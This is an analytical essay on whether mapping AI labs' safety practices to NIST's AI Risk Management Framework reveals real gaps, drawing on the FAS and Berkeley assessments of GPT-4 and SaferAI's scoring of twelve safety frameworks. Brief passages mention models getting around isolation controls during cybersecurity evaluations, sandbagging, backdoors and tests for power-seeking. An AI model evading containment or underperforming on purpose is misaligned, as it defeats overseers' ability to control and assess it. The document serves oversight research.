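# Does mapping an AI lab's safety practices to a voluntary risk framework reveal real gaps or only paper compliance?

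## What does it mean to map a lab's practices to a risk framework?

A risk management framework is a published list of what an organisation should have in place to control the dangers of its work. The best-known American one for artificial intelligence is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. Mapping an AI lab's practices to the framework means recording, for each item, what the lab does that corresponds to it. An item is a match if the mapper finds an adequate practice for it, and a gap if not.

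Labs map their own practices to find out what they have overlooked. Customers, researchers and officials map labs' practices to compare labs or to decide how far to trust them. Most of these people want to learn about deployed risk, which is the likelihood and severity of harm from AI systems as labs run them, whether for customers or inside the lab. People disagree about whether anyone can learn much about deployed risk from a finished table of matches and gaps. The answer depends a good deal on what the framework contains and how the mapper fills in the table.

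### The NIST framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, according to the agency's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*. In a 2020 law, Congress had directed NIST to write the framework. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to the resource-centre edition of *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework document itself, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), describes it as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size in any sector.

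The main part of the document, the core, has four functions. Each function contains categories, and each category contains subcategories, the smallest items and the ones mappers usually work with. A subcategory describes a desired outcome, such as an organisation having evaluated and documented the security of its system.

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
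| Govern | Policies, accountability and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | The purpose, setting and possible impacts of a system | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests, metrics and monitoring | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decisions about risks, responses to them and recovery | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

(Map with a capital letter is the function. It has no special connection with mapping, the comparison of a lab with the whole framework.)

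The subcategories differ widely in how much they require. Map 1.3 requires an organisation to understand and document its mission and its goals for AI. Measure 2.6 requires it to demonstrate that a system is safe before deployment, that the remaining risk stays within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. By a count of the wording, 37 of the 72 subcategories include documentation among the outcomes, including 15 of the 18 in the Map function. Most of these pair the document with an act, as in "evaluated and documented", and an outsider can see the document more easily than the act.

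NIST did not intend the core as a checklist. An organisation may apply all the subcategories or only some. Once it has a governance structure, it may take up the functions in any order.

NIST also states that the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Where no law or industry rule sets a limit, the organisation should define a reasonable one for itself. Two labs could therefore match exactly the same subcategories while one accepts ten times the chance of a serious accident. NIST does say that where a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. But NIST gives no threshold for "unacceptable", so in practice the organisation decides when this rule applies.

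NIST said in 2023 that evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems", would be "part of future NIST activities". It listed nine benefits that users could expect, including better processes, explicit go/no-go decisions about deployment, a stronger risk culture and more capacity for testing. All nine concern how an organisation works and what its people know, and none is a fall in the number or severity of harmful incidents. NIST also acknowledged that use of the framework alone will not give an organisation the right incentives.

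Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST has posted a notice above the web edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023) that a revised version is in progress. The notice cites the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST does not appear to have released a public draft as of early October 2026. The revision could change a lab's scores even if the lab's practices stay the same. For example, the third Govern category concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, but one of its two subcategories (Govern 3.2) is about defining who oversees AI systems and in what role. If NIST cut the whole category, it would also remove this item on human oversight unless it moved that subcategory elsewhere.

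Several companion documents accompany the core. The Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory, and NIST will update it after it updates the framework. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024 and released a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. The wording on NIST's website has also changed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that this is because a recent executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The AI RMF has kept its name so far, and NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on September 30, 2026, still lists it under that name.

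### Safety frameworks and certifiable standards

A safety framework, easily confused with a risk framework because of its name, is a lab's own published policy for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These policies usually set thresholds. The lab names a capability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and commits to particular safeguards once a model has the capability or comes near it. A threshold tied to a safeguard is a rough statement of risk tolerance, so a safety framework supplies some of what NIST left unspecified. It is also much narrower than the AI RMF, with little on privacy, bias or everyday reliability, and the lab can rewrite it. A mapper treats the safety framework as part of the evidence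 about the lab and checks that evidence against the AI RMF.

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation governs its AI work. The requirements use the word "shall", so an auditor can find that an organisation has failed one. An outside certification body inspects records and interviews staff, issues a certificate if the organisation conforms, and returns for periodic checks. The AI RMF has no comparable process. NIST issues no certificates under it and sets no pass mark, and nobody is obliged to check a company's claim to be "aligned with" the framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate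 covers only the management system, for which the organisation sets its own risk criteria, and a certified company can still release an unsafe model.

### How a mapper fills in the table

People in this field use the word "crosswalk" for two kinds of table. One pairs two frameworks, so that a company already working to ISO/IEC 42001 can see which clauses of that standard correspond to which AI RMF subcategories. Anyone with the two published documents can check the pairing. The other maps a lab's practices to a framework. One column lists the framework's items, and the other should record the lab's conduct. But conduct is hard to put in a table, so the mapper usually enters the lab's own description of it.

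The mapper first chooses which of the framework's items to assess. NIST lets users select, so one mapper may assess all 72 subcategories and another only the dozen or so that bear on severe harm, and their scores will not be comparable. The mapper then gathers evidence. An outsider uses the lab's safety framework, usage policies and system cards, which are the reports that labs publish alongside new models. A mapper with internal access can also use internal procedures, training records, system logs and interviews with staff.

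Most of the discretion lies in the next step, judging each item. NIST prescribes no template for AI RMF profiles, but in August 2026 it issued a draft guide to using AI tools for similar work on its separate Cybersecurity Framework. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*, one sample prompt is for sorting an organisation's policies into aligned, partially aligned, misaligned and not addressed. In another use case, the tool maps documents and interview notes to the framework's outcomes, records its assumptions and lists the gaps it observes. NIST stresses in the draft that these examples are not assessment or assurance methods, and that qualified people should review the tool's output.

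The difference between "misaligned" and "not addressed" matters for AI labs. If a lab's policy lets a product team overrule the safety team without review, the mapper can mark that practice "misaligned." If the public documents never mention who can overrule whom, the table will show a gap only because the documents leave the practice out, and the lab may have a good rule that it never published.

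The way a mapper weights and adds up the matches can change a lab's score by more than the differences that readers care about. Suppose a lab has 60 clear matches, 6 partial ones and 6 gaps. It scores 83 per cent (60/72) if partial matches count for nothing, 87.5 per cent if they count for half, and 92 per cent if they count in full. Suppose also that one of the gaps is the lack of any means to shut a system down. With equal weights, that gap lowers the score by 1/72, or about 1.4 points, the same as a failure to document the environmental impact of training. If the mapper instead gives each of the four functions a quarter of the score, the same gap lowers it by 1/(4 × 13), or 1.9 points, because Manage has only 13 subcategories, fewer than any other function. Neither figure reflects how much harm the missing control would have prevented. To account for that harm, the mapper has to find weights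 elsewhere and defend them.

How much evidence a mapping can draw on depends on who does it. A lab's own staff can in principle see everything, including the logs, though NIST notes that people responsible for one part of an AI system's lifecycle often cannot fully see the others. Staff also have an interest in the result. Outside researchers, such as those who mapped OpenAI's GPT-4 to the AI RMF, tend to be independent of the lab but limited to what it has published. An auditor under contract can read the lab's files and question its staff, but the contract sets the scope, and the lab is usually the client. Regulators can get more evidence where a statute lets them demand records. A voluntary framework does not give them that power by itself, although some laws now refer to such frameworks.

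### From a written control to an effective one

A control is a measure that a lab takes to reduce a risk. Evidence about a control can support four increasingly strong claims: that it is written down, that the lab has adopted it, that it operates consistently, and that it reduces the risk. Auditors of financial and security controls similarly distinguish a control's design from its operation over a period.

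Take a procedure for shutting down a misbehaving system. Its place in the framework is Manage 2.4, under which an organisation has mechanisms, and people who understand their responsibilities, to disengage or deactivate AI systems whose behaviour departs from their intended use. (Shutting down undesired behaviour is also among the ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, that NIST and two US security agencies issued in 2026, as ExecutiveGov reports.)

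At the written level, the lab has a policy that lets the engineer on call stop any agent that goes outside its permitted task. A mapper can confirm this by reading the policy, and so can anyone else if the lab has published it.

The lab has adopted the procedure if engineers have built the stop mechanism, managers have drawn up a rota of people to operate it, and those people know they may use it without first getting an executive's approval. The evidence would come from system settings, training records and conversations with the engineers, little of which is public.

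To check whether the procedure operates consistently, an auditor needs records from a period of time. The auditor might take every alert from the past six months, including those on nights and weekends, pick out the ones that met the policy's conditions for stopping a run, and count how many led to a stop and how quickly. A lab whose engineers stopped 19 out of 20 such runs has a different control from a lab whose engineers stopped 11 out of 20, even if the two policies are identical.

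A procedure can pass that inspection and still not reduce the risk. If an agent needs ten minutes to copy a set of passwords, and the alert comes forty minutes after it starts to misbehave, stopping it promptly after every alert prevents very little. Stopping one copy of the agent also prevents little if other copies keep running elsewhere. To show that the procedure reduces risk, the lab needs realistic drills, or a record of incidents in which a stop came in time, and some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

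NIST's wording sets a standard well up this scale. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms that the organisation has in place and applies, and Measure 1.2 calls for the organisation to assess regularly whether its existing controls are effective. A mapper who awards a match on Manage 2.4 after reading only a policy is therefore applying a looser standard than the text sets. Mappers outside the lab often have little choice, because the policy is all they can get.

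Defenders of mapping say that it finds missing controls. Somebody who works through 72 items will probably find a few that nobody at the lab had considered, and NIST says that comparing an organisation's current practice with its target "likely reveals gaps to be addressed". If no one at a lab can produce a shutdown procedure or name the person who would carry it out, the mapper has learned something important with little effort. Sceptics answer that mapping rarely checks more than what is written down. A lab can close a gap by writing two pages, and its score rises by the same amount whether or not an engineer ever reads them. The result is paper compliance, meaning that documents satisfy the framework while the practices they describe are absent or do not work.

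These positions are less opposed than they sound, because the defenders are mostly talking about gaps and the sceptics about matches. NIST's remark also concerns an organisation that examines itself, whose staff can ask colleagues whether a practice exists. For them, a gap is fairly good evidence that the lab lacks the control, though engineers sometimes follow sound routines that nobody has written down. For an outsider, the same gap may only mean that the lab hasn't published anything about the practice, and a match may only mean that it has a well-drafted policy. The two camps still disagree about how many of the gaps in a published mapping are controls the lab lacks, and how many of the matches are practices that the logs would show it follows.

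## What did mapping GPT-4 and its rivals to the NIST framework show?

In 2023, two groups outside the labs assessed AI models against the AI RMF, which NIST had released that January. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, examined how OpenAI prepared GPT-4 for release. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a more detailed version of the framework for large models and tried it on GPT-4 and three competitors. Both groups worked from public documents, so they could confirm that a lab described a practice but had little way to check whether it worked.

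### GPT-4 and the four functions

FAS examined how closely OpenAI's own process, as described in the GPT-4 system card, resembled what NIST recommends. It did not suggest that OpenAI had applied the framework, which came out about two months before GPT-4's release in March 2023.

OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts as red-teamers, people who try to make a system fail or cause harm. They tested, among other things, whether GPT-4 would give biased answers, help someone produce a pathogen, or make plans to gain power. OpenAI then trained many of the bad responses out of the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones.

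FAS matched this work to three of the four functions. Under Map, OpenAI had chosen the areas for the red-teamers to investigate, including some where language models had already caused harm and others that seemed likely to be important. Under Measure, it had relied largely on the red-teamers' qualitative findings, along with internal quantitative tests for categories such as hate speech and self-harm advice. Under Manage, it had used the human ratings, shaped the original training data, and programmed in some behaviours directly.

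The comparison has no entry for Govern, the function concerned with the organisation itself, probably because system cards mostly describe a model and the tests on it. A mapper who relies on one has little to enter about who at the company can delay a release. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues at Berkeley, 2023) describes the upheaval as a sign of how fragile voluntary commitments are when they depend on executives' support. Readers could not have learned of this weakness from the GPT-4 mapping, because it did not cover how OpenAI was governed.

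The matches under Measure and Manage did not mean that the work was good enough. OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-4 still agreed to write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. FAS concluded that the controls were not robust, and quoted two of the outside testers. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had examined the model for "emergent" risks, said its testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons". Aviv Ovadya, another red-teamer, said that red-teaming alone was not enough. He wanted companies to work out how a system might harm an institution or a public good, and then use the same system to help build defences. A reader would have learned more about GPT-4's risks from these comments and OpenAI's list of failures than from the three matches.

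### What counts as "regularly"?

FAS argued that NIST's guidance provides no way to decide whether a lab's practice is adequate. For example, NIST recommends that organisations "regularly" evaluate the costs of failure to inform their go/no-go decisions about deployment, but it does not specify how often, or how high a cost should stop a release. The answers have to depend partly on the use, since people can tolerate more errors from a program that classifies the tone of a text than from one that helps doctors make decisions. But a lab that did this evaluation once a year and a lab that did it every week could both claim to follow the recommendation.

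The phrase "intended purpose" is harder to apply to a large language model. Under Manage 1.1, an organisation determines whether its system achieves its intended purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. The purpose of a program that looks for tumours in X-rays is easy to state, and a hospital can test whether the program achieves it. Developers of a large language model don't expect to know its full range of uses when they release it. Map 1.1 similarly calls for an understanding of the settings in which people will use the system. FAS found that the range of settings for GPT-4 was too vast to understand cleanly except at a very high level of abstraction. A lab could meet both items with a few general sentences, and a mapper would have no grounds in the text to reject the match.

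Interpretability, the ability to understand how a system arrives at its output, was the closest thing to an outright gap in the comparison. NIST lists it among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and OpenAI did not describe GPT-4 as interpretable. The model could explain its answers, but nobody knew how well those explanations reflected its internal workings. This gap was real, though it would have appeared in any lab's table. In *Future Proof?*, slides for an October talk, Barrett (2023) gave interpretability as an example of a factor that the whole field lacked effective ways to evaluate. A regulator can learn something about the technology from such a gap, but it doesn't help a customer choose between labs.

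FAS did not consider the loose wording a defect in the framework as NIST designed it, because NIST leaves risk tolerance to the user and developers can do more than the minimum. But it wanted stricter guidelines to follow, and recommended that NIST develop metrics and benchmarks for judging whether a lab had adequately achieved each function. It also cited a much more demanding standard from Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, who argued that companies should have to prove a system will do no harm before they release it. Judging by its system card, GPT-4 would have failed that test. The same facts counted as matches under the AI RMF, so the mapping alone could not settle whether OpenAI had done enough.

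*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper proposing an approach to risk management for high-risk AI, makes a similar complaint, though it credits NIST with introducing a common language for discussing risk. It also points out that NIST wrote the AI RMF for all AI systems, including small ones with little impact. The Berkeley project was an attempt to address that problem.

### Rating four models

The Berkeley team published version 1.0 of its profile, an adaptation of the AI RMF for general-purpose models, in November 2023. The team had worked on the profile for more than a year and taken comments from over 100 people, according to Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2024) in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)*. The profile adds guidance for developers of large models under NIST's subcategories and lists nine steps as the minimum they should take.

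| High-priority step | AI RMF subcategories |
|---|---|
| Check the other steps before every major go/no-go decision | Manage 1.1 |
| Take responsibility for the risk work that the developer is best placed to do | Govern 2.1 |
| Set risk-tolerance thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks | Map 1.5 |
| Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts | Map 1.1 |
| Identify whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic impacts | Map 5.1 |
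| Use red teams to find dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities | Measure 1.1 |
| Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | Measure 1.1, Measure 3.2 |
| Apply controls that reduce risk throughout the model's lifecycle | Manage 1.3, Manage 2.3, Manage 2.4 |
| Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organisation | Govern 4.2 |

The nine steps refer to only 11 of NIST's 72 subcategories, but a lab could not do well on the steps through good paperwork about, say, workforce training. Under the step on thresholds, developers would also state how much risk is too much, which would fill the gap FAS had complained about.

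Before publishing the profile, Barrett and colleagues tried out a draft on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. For each model and each step, raters scored the developer's fulfilment of the guidance as High, Medium or Low and recorded their reasons. If they found too little information, they entered Unclear. The team presented this as a test of whether the guidance would work in practice, and said it could help illustrate what the steps mean for real systems. They acknowledged that they had used only public information and had applied the guidance afterwards and from outside, whereas a developer would apply it while building the model.

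The Unclear rating was an improvement on a plain table of matches and gaps because it separates a lack of public information from a known shortcoming. But anyone who wants a total score has to decide how to count it. Suppose a hypothetical model has four Highs, two Lows and three Unclears, with two points for a High, one for a Medium and none for a Low. If an Unclear counts as zero, the model scores 8 out of 18, or 44 per cent, which treats secrecy as failure. If the Unclears are left out, it scores 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent, but a lab can then protect its score by publishing nothing about its weakest practices.

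An "Unclear" rating is more worrying for some steps than for others. Labs make go/no-go decisions internally, so an outsider might see no evidence of even a very careful one. But if a lab has told the public nothing about a model's risks, it has failed at least the public part of reporting to outsiders, whatever it does internally.

An outsider can sometimes also establish a gap from how a lab released its model. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Manage 2.4 covers shutting systems down, and a developer that gives away the weights is in effect unable to shut down the systems that others build with them, as the Berkeley team noted in its 2024 letter to NIST. A mapper can be sure of this gap in control over deployed systems without reading any internal documents. The gap does not necessarily make the model more dangerous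 overall, since Barrett also listed security and safety benefits for users among the effects of open release.

There is reason to be wary of the matches in this exercise, because the team drew its guidance partly from what leading developers were already doing. The 2025 version of the profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), names DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face as sources of such examples. It cites the list of possible misuses that OpenAI published with GPT-2 in 2019, and it uses GPT-4 to illustrate the value of increasing a model's scale gradually. Copying good practice is a sensible way to write guidance that companies can follow. But when OpenAI scores well on a step modelled on its own conduct, the score shows that OpenAI resembles the best practice of the time, which may still be poor.

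### The second version of the test

Version 1.1 of the profile came out in January 2025, and Barrett and colleagues repeated their retrospective test on newer models in a separate document. By then they had added guidance on red-teaming and protecting model weights, expanded the sections on manipulation and sandbagging (when a model underperforms in a test of dangerous capabilities), and included actions from NIST's July 2024 generative AI profile.

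These additions complicate any comparison between the two rounds. A developer that did the same things in 2023 and 2025 could slip from High to Medium because the later guidance is more demanding. A developer could also improve a great deal and keep the same rating. To separate changes in practice from changes in the guidance, somebody would have to rate the old models against the new guidance, or the new models against the old.

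Parts of the profile do answer the complaint about vague words. For Manage 1.1, Barrett and colleagues tell developers to count potential uses as well as the originally intended ones when they consider a model's "intended purpose", so a lab can't meet the item by defining that purpose narrowly. For Manage 1.3, they say developers should increase the computing power used to train frontier models by no more than, for example, three times at each step, and test the model after each increase. A lab that wanted ten times the computing power of its last model would have to stop and test at three times and nine times on the way. An auditor with access to the training records could check this quickly.

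Most of the guidance is less exact. Under the profile, for instance, developers should rule out risks with a "substantial probability" of catastrophic outcomes that they have not adequately mitigated, but sensible people could disagree about both "substantial" and "adequately". The threefold limit is only an example, and a lab could respect it while testing badly at every stage.

### Labs' own mappings

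Neither of these comparisons came from a lab. A lab could publish a table giving its evidence for each of the 72 subcategories, but such tables seem to be rare. One reason is that NIST doesn't require them. An honest table would also give critics a list of the lab's gaps.

Tables that map one framework to another are easier to find. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1 each map to both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. These two private standards are more detailed, and a company that meets one of them can trace its controls back to NIST's items. However, the mapping covers only the standards, so it doesn't show whether the company's controls work.

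FAS recommended that labs explain how well their practices work and how they could still fail, in addition to describing them. Barrett and colleagues want developers to record the controls they considered and the reasons for their choices, and to share much of this in system cards. They say a lab can responsibly omit details such as security vulnerabilities from public documents, especially if auditors can see them. This exception is reasonable, but it means outsiders should expect even careful labs to leave some security details unpublished.

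### One subcategory at different depths

A match with the framework can conceal a lot, as Measure 2.7 shows. It calls for an organisation to evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system. FAS observed that NIST's Playbook suggests red-teaming as one way to do this. GPT-4 matches the measure because more than 50 experts red-teamed it and OpenAI wrote up the results.

By late 2025, some tests had become much more structured. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares testing at eight companies, reports that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety evaluations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Anthropic tested the model against thresholds set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, including whether it could help people with little expertise carry out the core steps of making a biological threat. In some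 tests, which Anthropic developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the model had to work through long virology tasks as an agent. Anthropic did not evaluate chemical risks.

OpenAI's testing seems to have improved as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the company with "strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment", three years after one of OpenAI's outside testers called the work on GPT-4 insufficient. A mapper who accepts red-teaming as evidence for Measure 2.7 would enter a match for GPT-4 in 2023, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and OpenAI's testing in 2026, so the mapping would show no difference between them.

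A stricter mapper might refuse all three, because the Berkeley profile's guidance on Measure 2.7 covers matters such as protecting a model's weights from theft, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later. Asking GPT-4 for misinformation or giving Claude a virology problem does not test for either. The Berkeley team put its own red-teaming step under Measure 1.1, which covers choosing methods for measuring risk. So the two mappings of GPT-4 placed the same exercise under different items, and a mapper who worked through all 72 subcategories could easily credit it twice.

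Testing a model well also doesn't show whether the lab can contain it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations run with reduced safeguards. A table that records only whether a lab has a control would count those controls as a match, even though they failed.

### What a match or a gap tells the reader

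Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much a match should change our confidence that a control works, meaning that it reduces the risk. The calculation needs three figures: how likely we thought the control was to work before the mapping, how often working controls get a match, and how often failing controls get one. The figures that follow are invented.

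Suppose a lab's own staff map 200 controls, of which 100 work and 100 fail. The mappers can look for documents anywhere in the company, and they award a match if they find a suitable one. They find one for 95 per cent of the working controls and 80 per cent of the failing ones, because it's easy to write a policy for a control that does not work. For a single control, the chance that it works given a match is

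(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54.

A match raises the chance that a control works only from 50 to 54 per cent, which hardly justifies the effort. A gap is much more informative. Only 5 of the working controls have a gap, compared with 20 of the failing ones, so a control with a gap has a 20/25, or 80 per cent, chance of failing.

The same figures show how a mapping can find real problems and still give false comfort. Of the 25 gaps in the table, 20 are failing controls, which supports the case for mapping. But 80 of the 175 matches are also failing controls, so if the lab fixed every gap, it would still have 80 of its original 100 failing controls.

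When an outsider finds a gap, the lab may simply not have published anything about that control. Suppose that public documents omit 40 per cent of working controls and 70 per cent of failing ones, perhaps because labs prefer to write about what they do well. If half of all controls work, a gap raises the chance of failure from 50 per cent to 64 per cent (70/110). If the outsider counts every mention as a match, a match raises the chance that the control works from 50 per cent to 67 per cent (60/90). With these figures a match is slightly more informative than a gap, whereas inside the lab a gap is more informative.

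This reversal depends on how often controls get a match. Suppose a share *a* of working controls and a smaller share *b* of failing controls get one. A working control is then *a*/*b* times as likely as a failing one to get a match, and a failing control is (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) times as likely as a working one to show a gap. The second ratio is larger than the first when *a* + *b* is greater than 1, and smaller when *a* + *b* is less than 1. Gaps are therefore more informative than matches when matches are easy to get, and less informative when matches are hard to get.

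An auditor who requires months of operating records before accepting a match will reject some working controls because nobody kept good records, but will accept very few failing ones.

| Mapper (all figures invented) | Working controls with a match | Failing controls with a match | Control works, given a match | Control fails, given a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff who accept documents | 95% | 80% | 54% | 80% |
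| Outsider who counts public mentions | 60% | 30% | 67% | 64% |
| Auditor who requires operating records | 60% | 5% | 92% | 70% |

The significance of a gap also depends on how likely the control was to work in the first place. If a reader already has good reason to think that 80 per cent of a lab's controls work, a gap in the staff's own mapping raises the chance that the control doesn't work from 20 per cent to only 50 per cent. The reader should ask about that control before concluding anything.

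A reader also cannot add up matches as if each were new evidence. Two independent matches at the staff's rates would raise an even chance to 59 per cent. But if both rest on the same red-teaming exercise, entered under both Measure 1.1 and Measure 2.7, the figure should stay at about 54 per cent.

A lab's silence about its security could even be mildly reassuring. Suppose labs with strong security follow the Berkeley advice and keep the details private, while labs with weak security advertise what little they have. If 60 per cent of working controls and 50 per cent of failing ones go unmentioned, silence about a control lowers the estimated chance that it is failing from 50 to about 45 per cent. This case may be unusual, but an outsider who treats every silence about security as a gap assumes that it never happens.

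Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI labs. In the first case, where staff accept documents, the result depends mostly on the share of failing controls that still get a match. If that share falls from 80 to 20 per cent, and 95 per cent of working controls still get a match, then a matched control has an 83 per cent chance of working and a control marked as a gap has a 94 per cent chance of failing. Sceptics of mapping are in effect claiming that the share is near 80 per cent, and defenders who want people to trust the matches have to show that it is much lower.

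## What gaps appear when many labs are scored, and do the scorers agree?

Scoring many companies on the same items shows which practices nearly all of them leave out and which at least one has already adopted. Researchers have done this several times since 2023, mostly with criteria other than NIST's. Their results are the best evidence that mapping finds real gaps, but they differ enough to limit how far a reader should trust any one score.

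### Twelve safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the documents without scoring them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, working at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

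The team used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One requires a framework to state the most risk the company will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks. A company scores 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, 25 if it covers part of it in little detail, and 50, 75, 90 or 100 for increasingly full coverage. Saying the company "may" do something scores lower than saying it will. The team weighted the criteria by importance within four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the total.

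Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest, with 8, and the median was 18. These figures slightly overstate the industry's performance because they exclude companies that promised a framework but never published one.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, is 54 per cent, three times the median.

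| Group of criteria | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Combining the best provisions from all the companies would give a governance score of 75 per cent, but the median company scores only 20. That gap is good evidence against a lab's claim that a missing practice is impractical. Labs could also copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. The combined score for risk analysis is much lower, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet. A regulator could reasonably press companies on governance now while funding research into how to measure the risks.

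### The gaps that labs share

None of the twelve companies committed to open-ended testing for kinds of risk it had not already listed. Nine scored zero on this, and Amazon, G42 (a technology company in the United Arab Emirates) and NVIDIA scored at most 10 per cent for hints that their tests might turn up something new. Most companies watch two to four areas, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a workstream for adding new categories of risk, but OpenAI later left it out.

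All twelve labs scored below 25 per cent on setting a risk tolerance. Some gave figures for the scale of harm that concerned them. xAI referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither said what probability of such an event it would accept. NIST left this limit for organisations to set, but the labs' policies mostly don't set it.

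Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, meaning checks by staff independent of the people managing the risk. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, for stating that its framework falls under the company's independent internal audit. This gap also makes the matches harder to trust, because internal auditors would normally find out whether a written control operates.

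All twelve companies also scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed.

Unreported practices are less likely to explain these gaps than those in the GPT-4 mapping. Companies use safety frameworks to state their commitments, so if a framework omits a commitment, an outsider can usually assume that the company hasn't made it publicly. A lab might well have a private limit on the risk it will accept, but outsiders couldn't hold it to that limit.

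The number of companies that left out the same thing also matters. Suppose all twelve had a process for finding unknown risks, and each had a 40 per cent chance of not writing it down. If they decided independently, the chance that all twelve would leave it out would be 0.4^12, or about 1 in 60,000. The true chance is higher, because companies read each other's frameworks and may omit the same things for the same reasons. Still, it is hard to believe that all twelve have the process and none mentioned it.

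Other reviewers found similar weaknesses using a different standard. Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that companies' practices fell below emerging standards, including this code. They said companies still failed to meet basic requirements such as independent oversight, transparent threat modelling, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. This was an expert judgement across the industry and does not establish that any particular company had broken the law. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the code's provisions, and suggest that mapping the two could help assess compliance.

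### Finding changes between versions

Fixed criteria can also show when a company has weakened a commitment. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, and both lost marks on several criteria.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3.0 drops the example and uses "historical rates" as the comparison. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils with a role in governance, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind previously said it would update its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) through red-teaming and revised threat models. It now says it may update them if post-release monitoring makes this necessary.

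xAI's draft of February 2025 included a commitment to have outside red-teamers test its safeguards. In the version of August 2025, xAI says only that it may show outside red-teamers unredacted versions of its publications. It had also committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and now says that it may do so.

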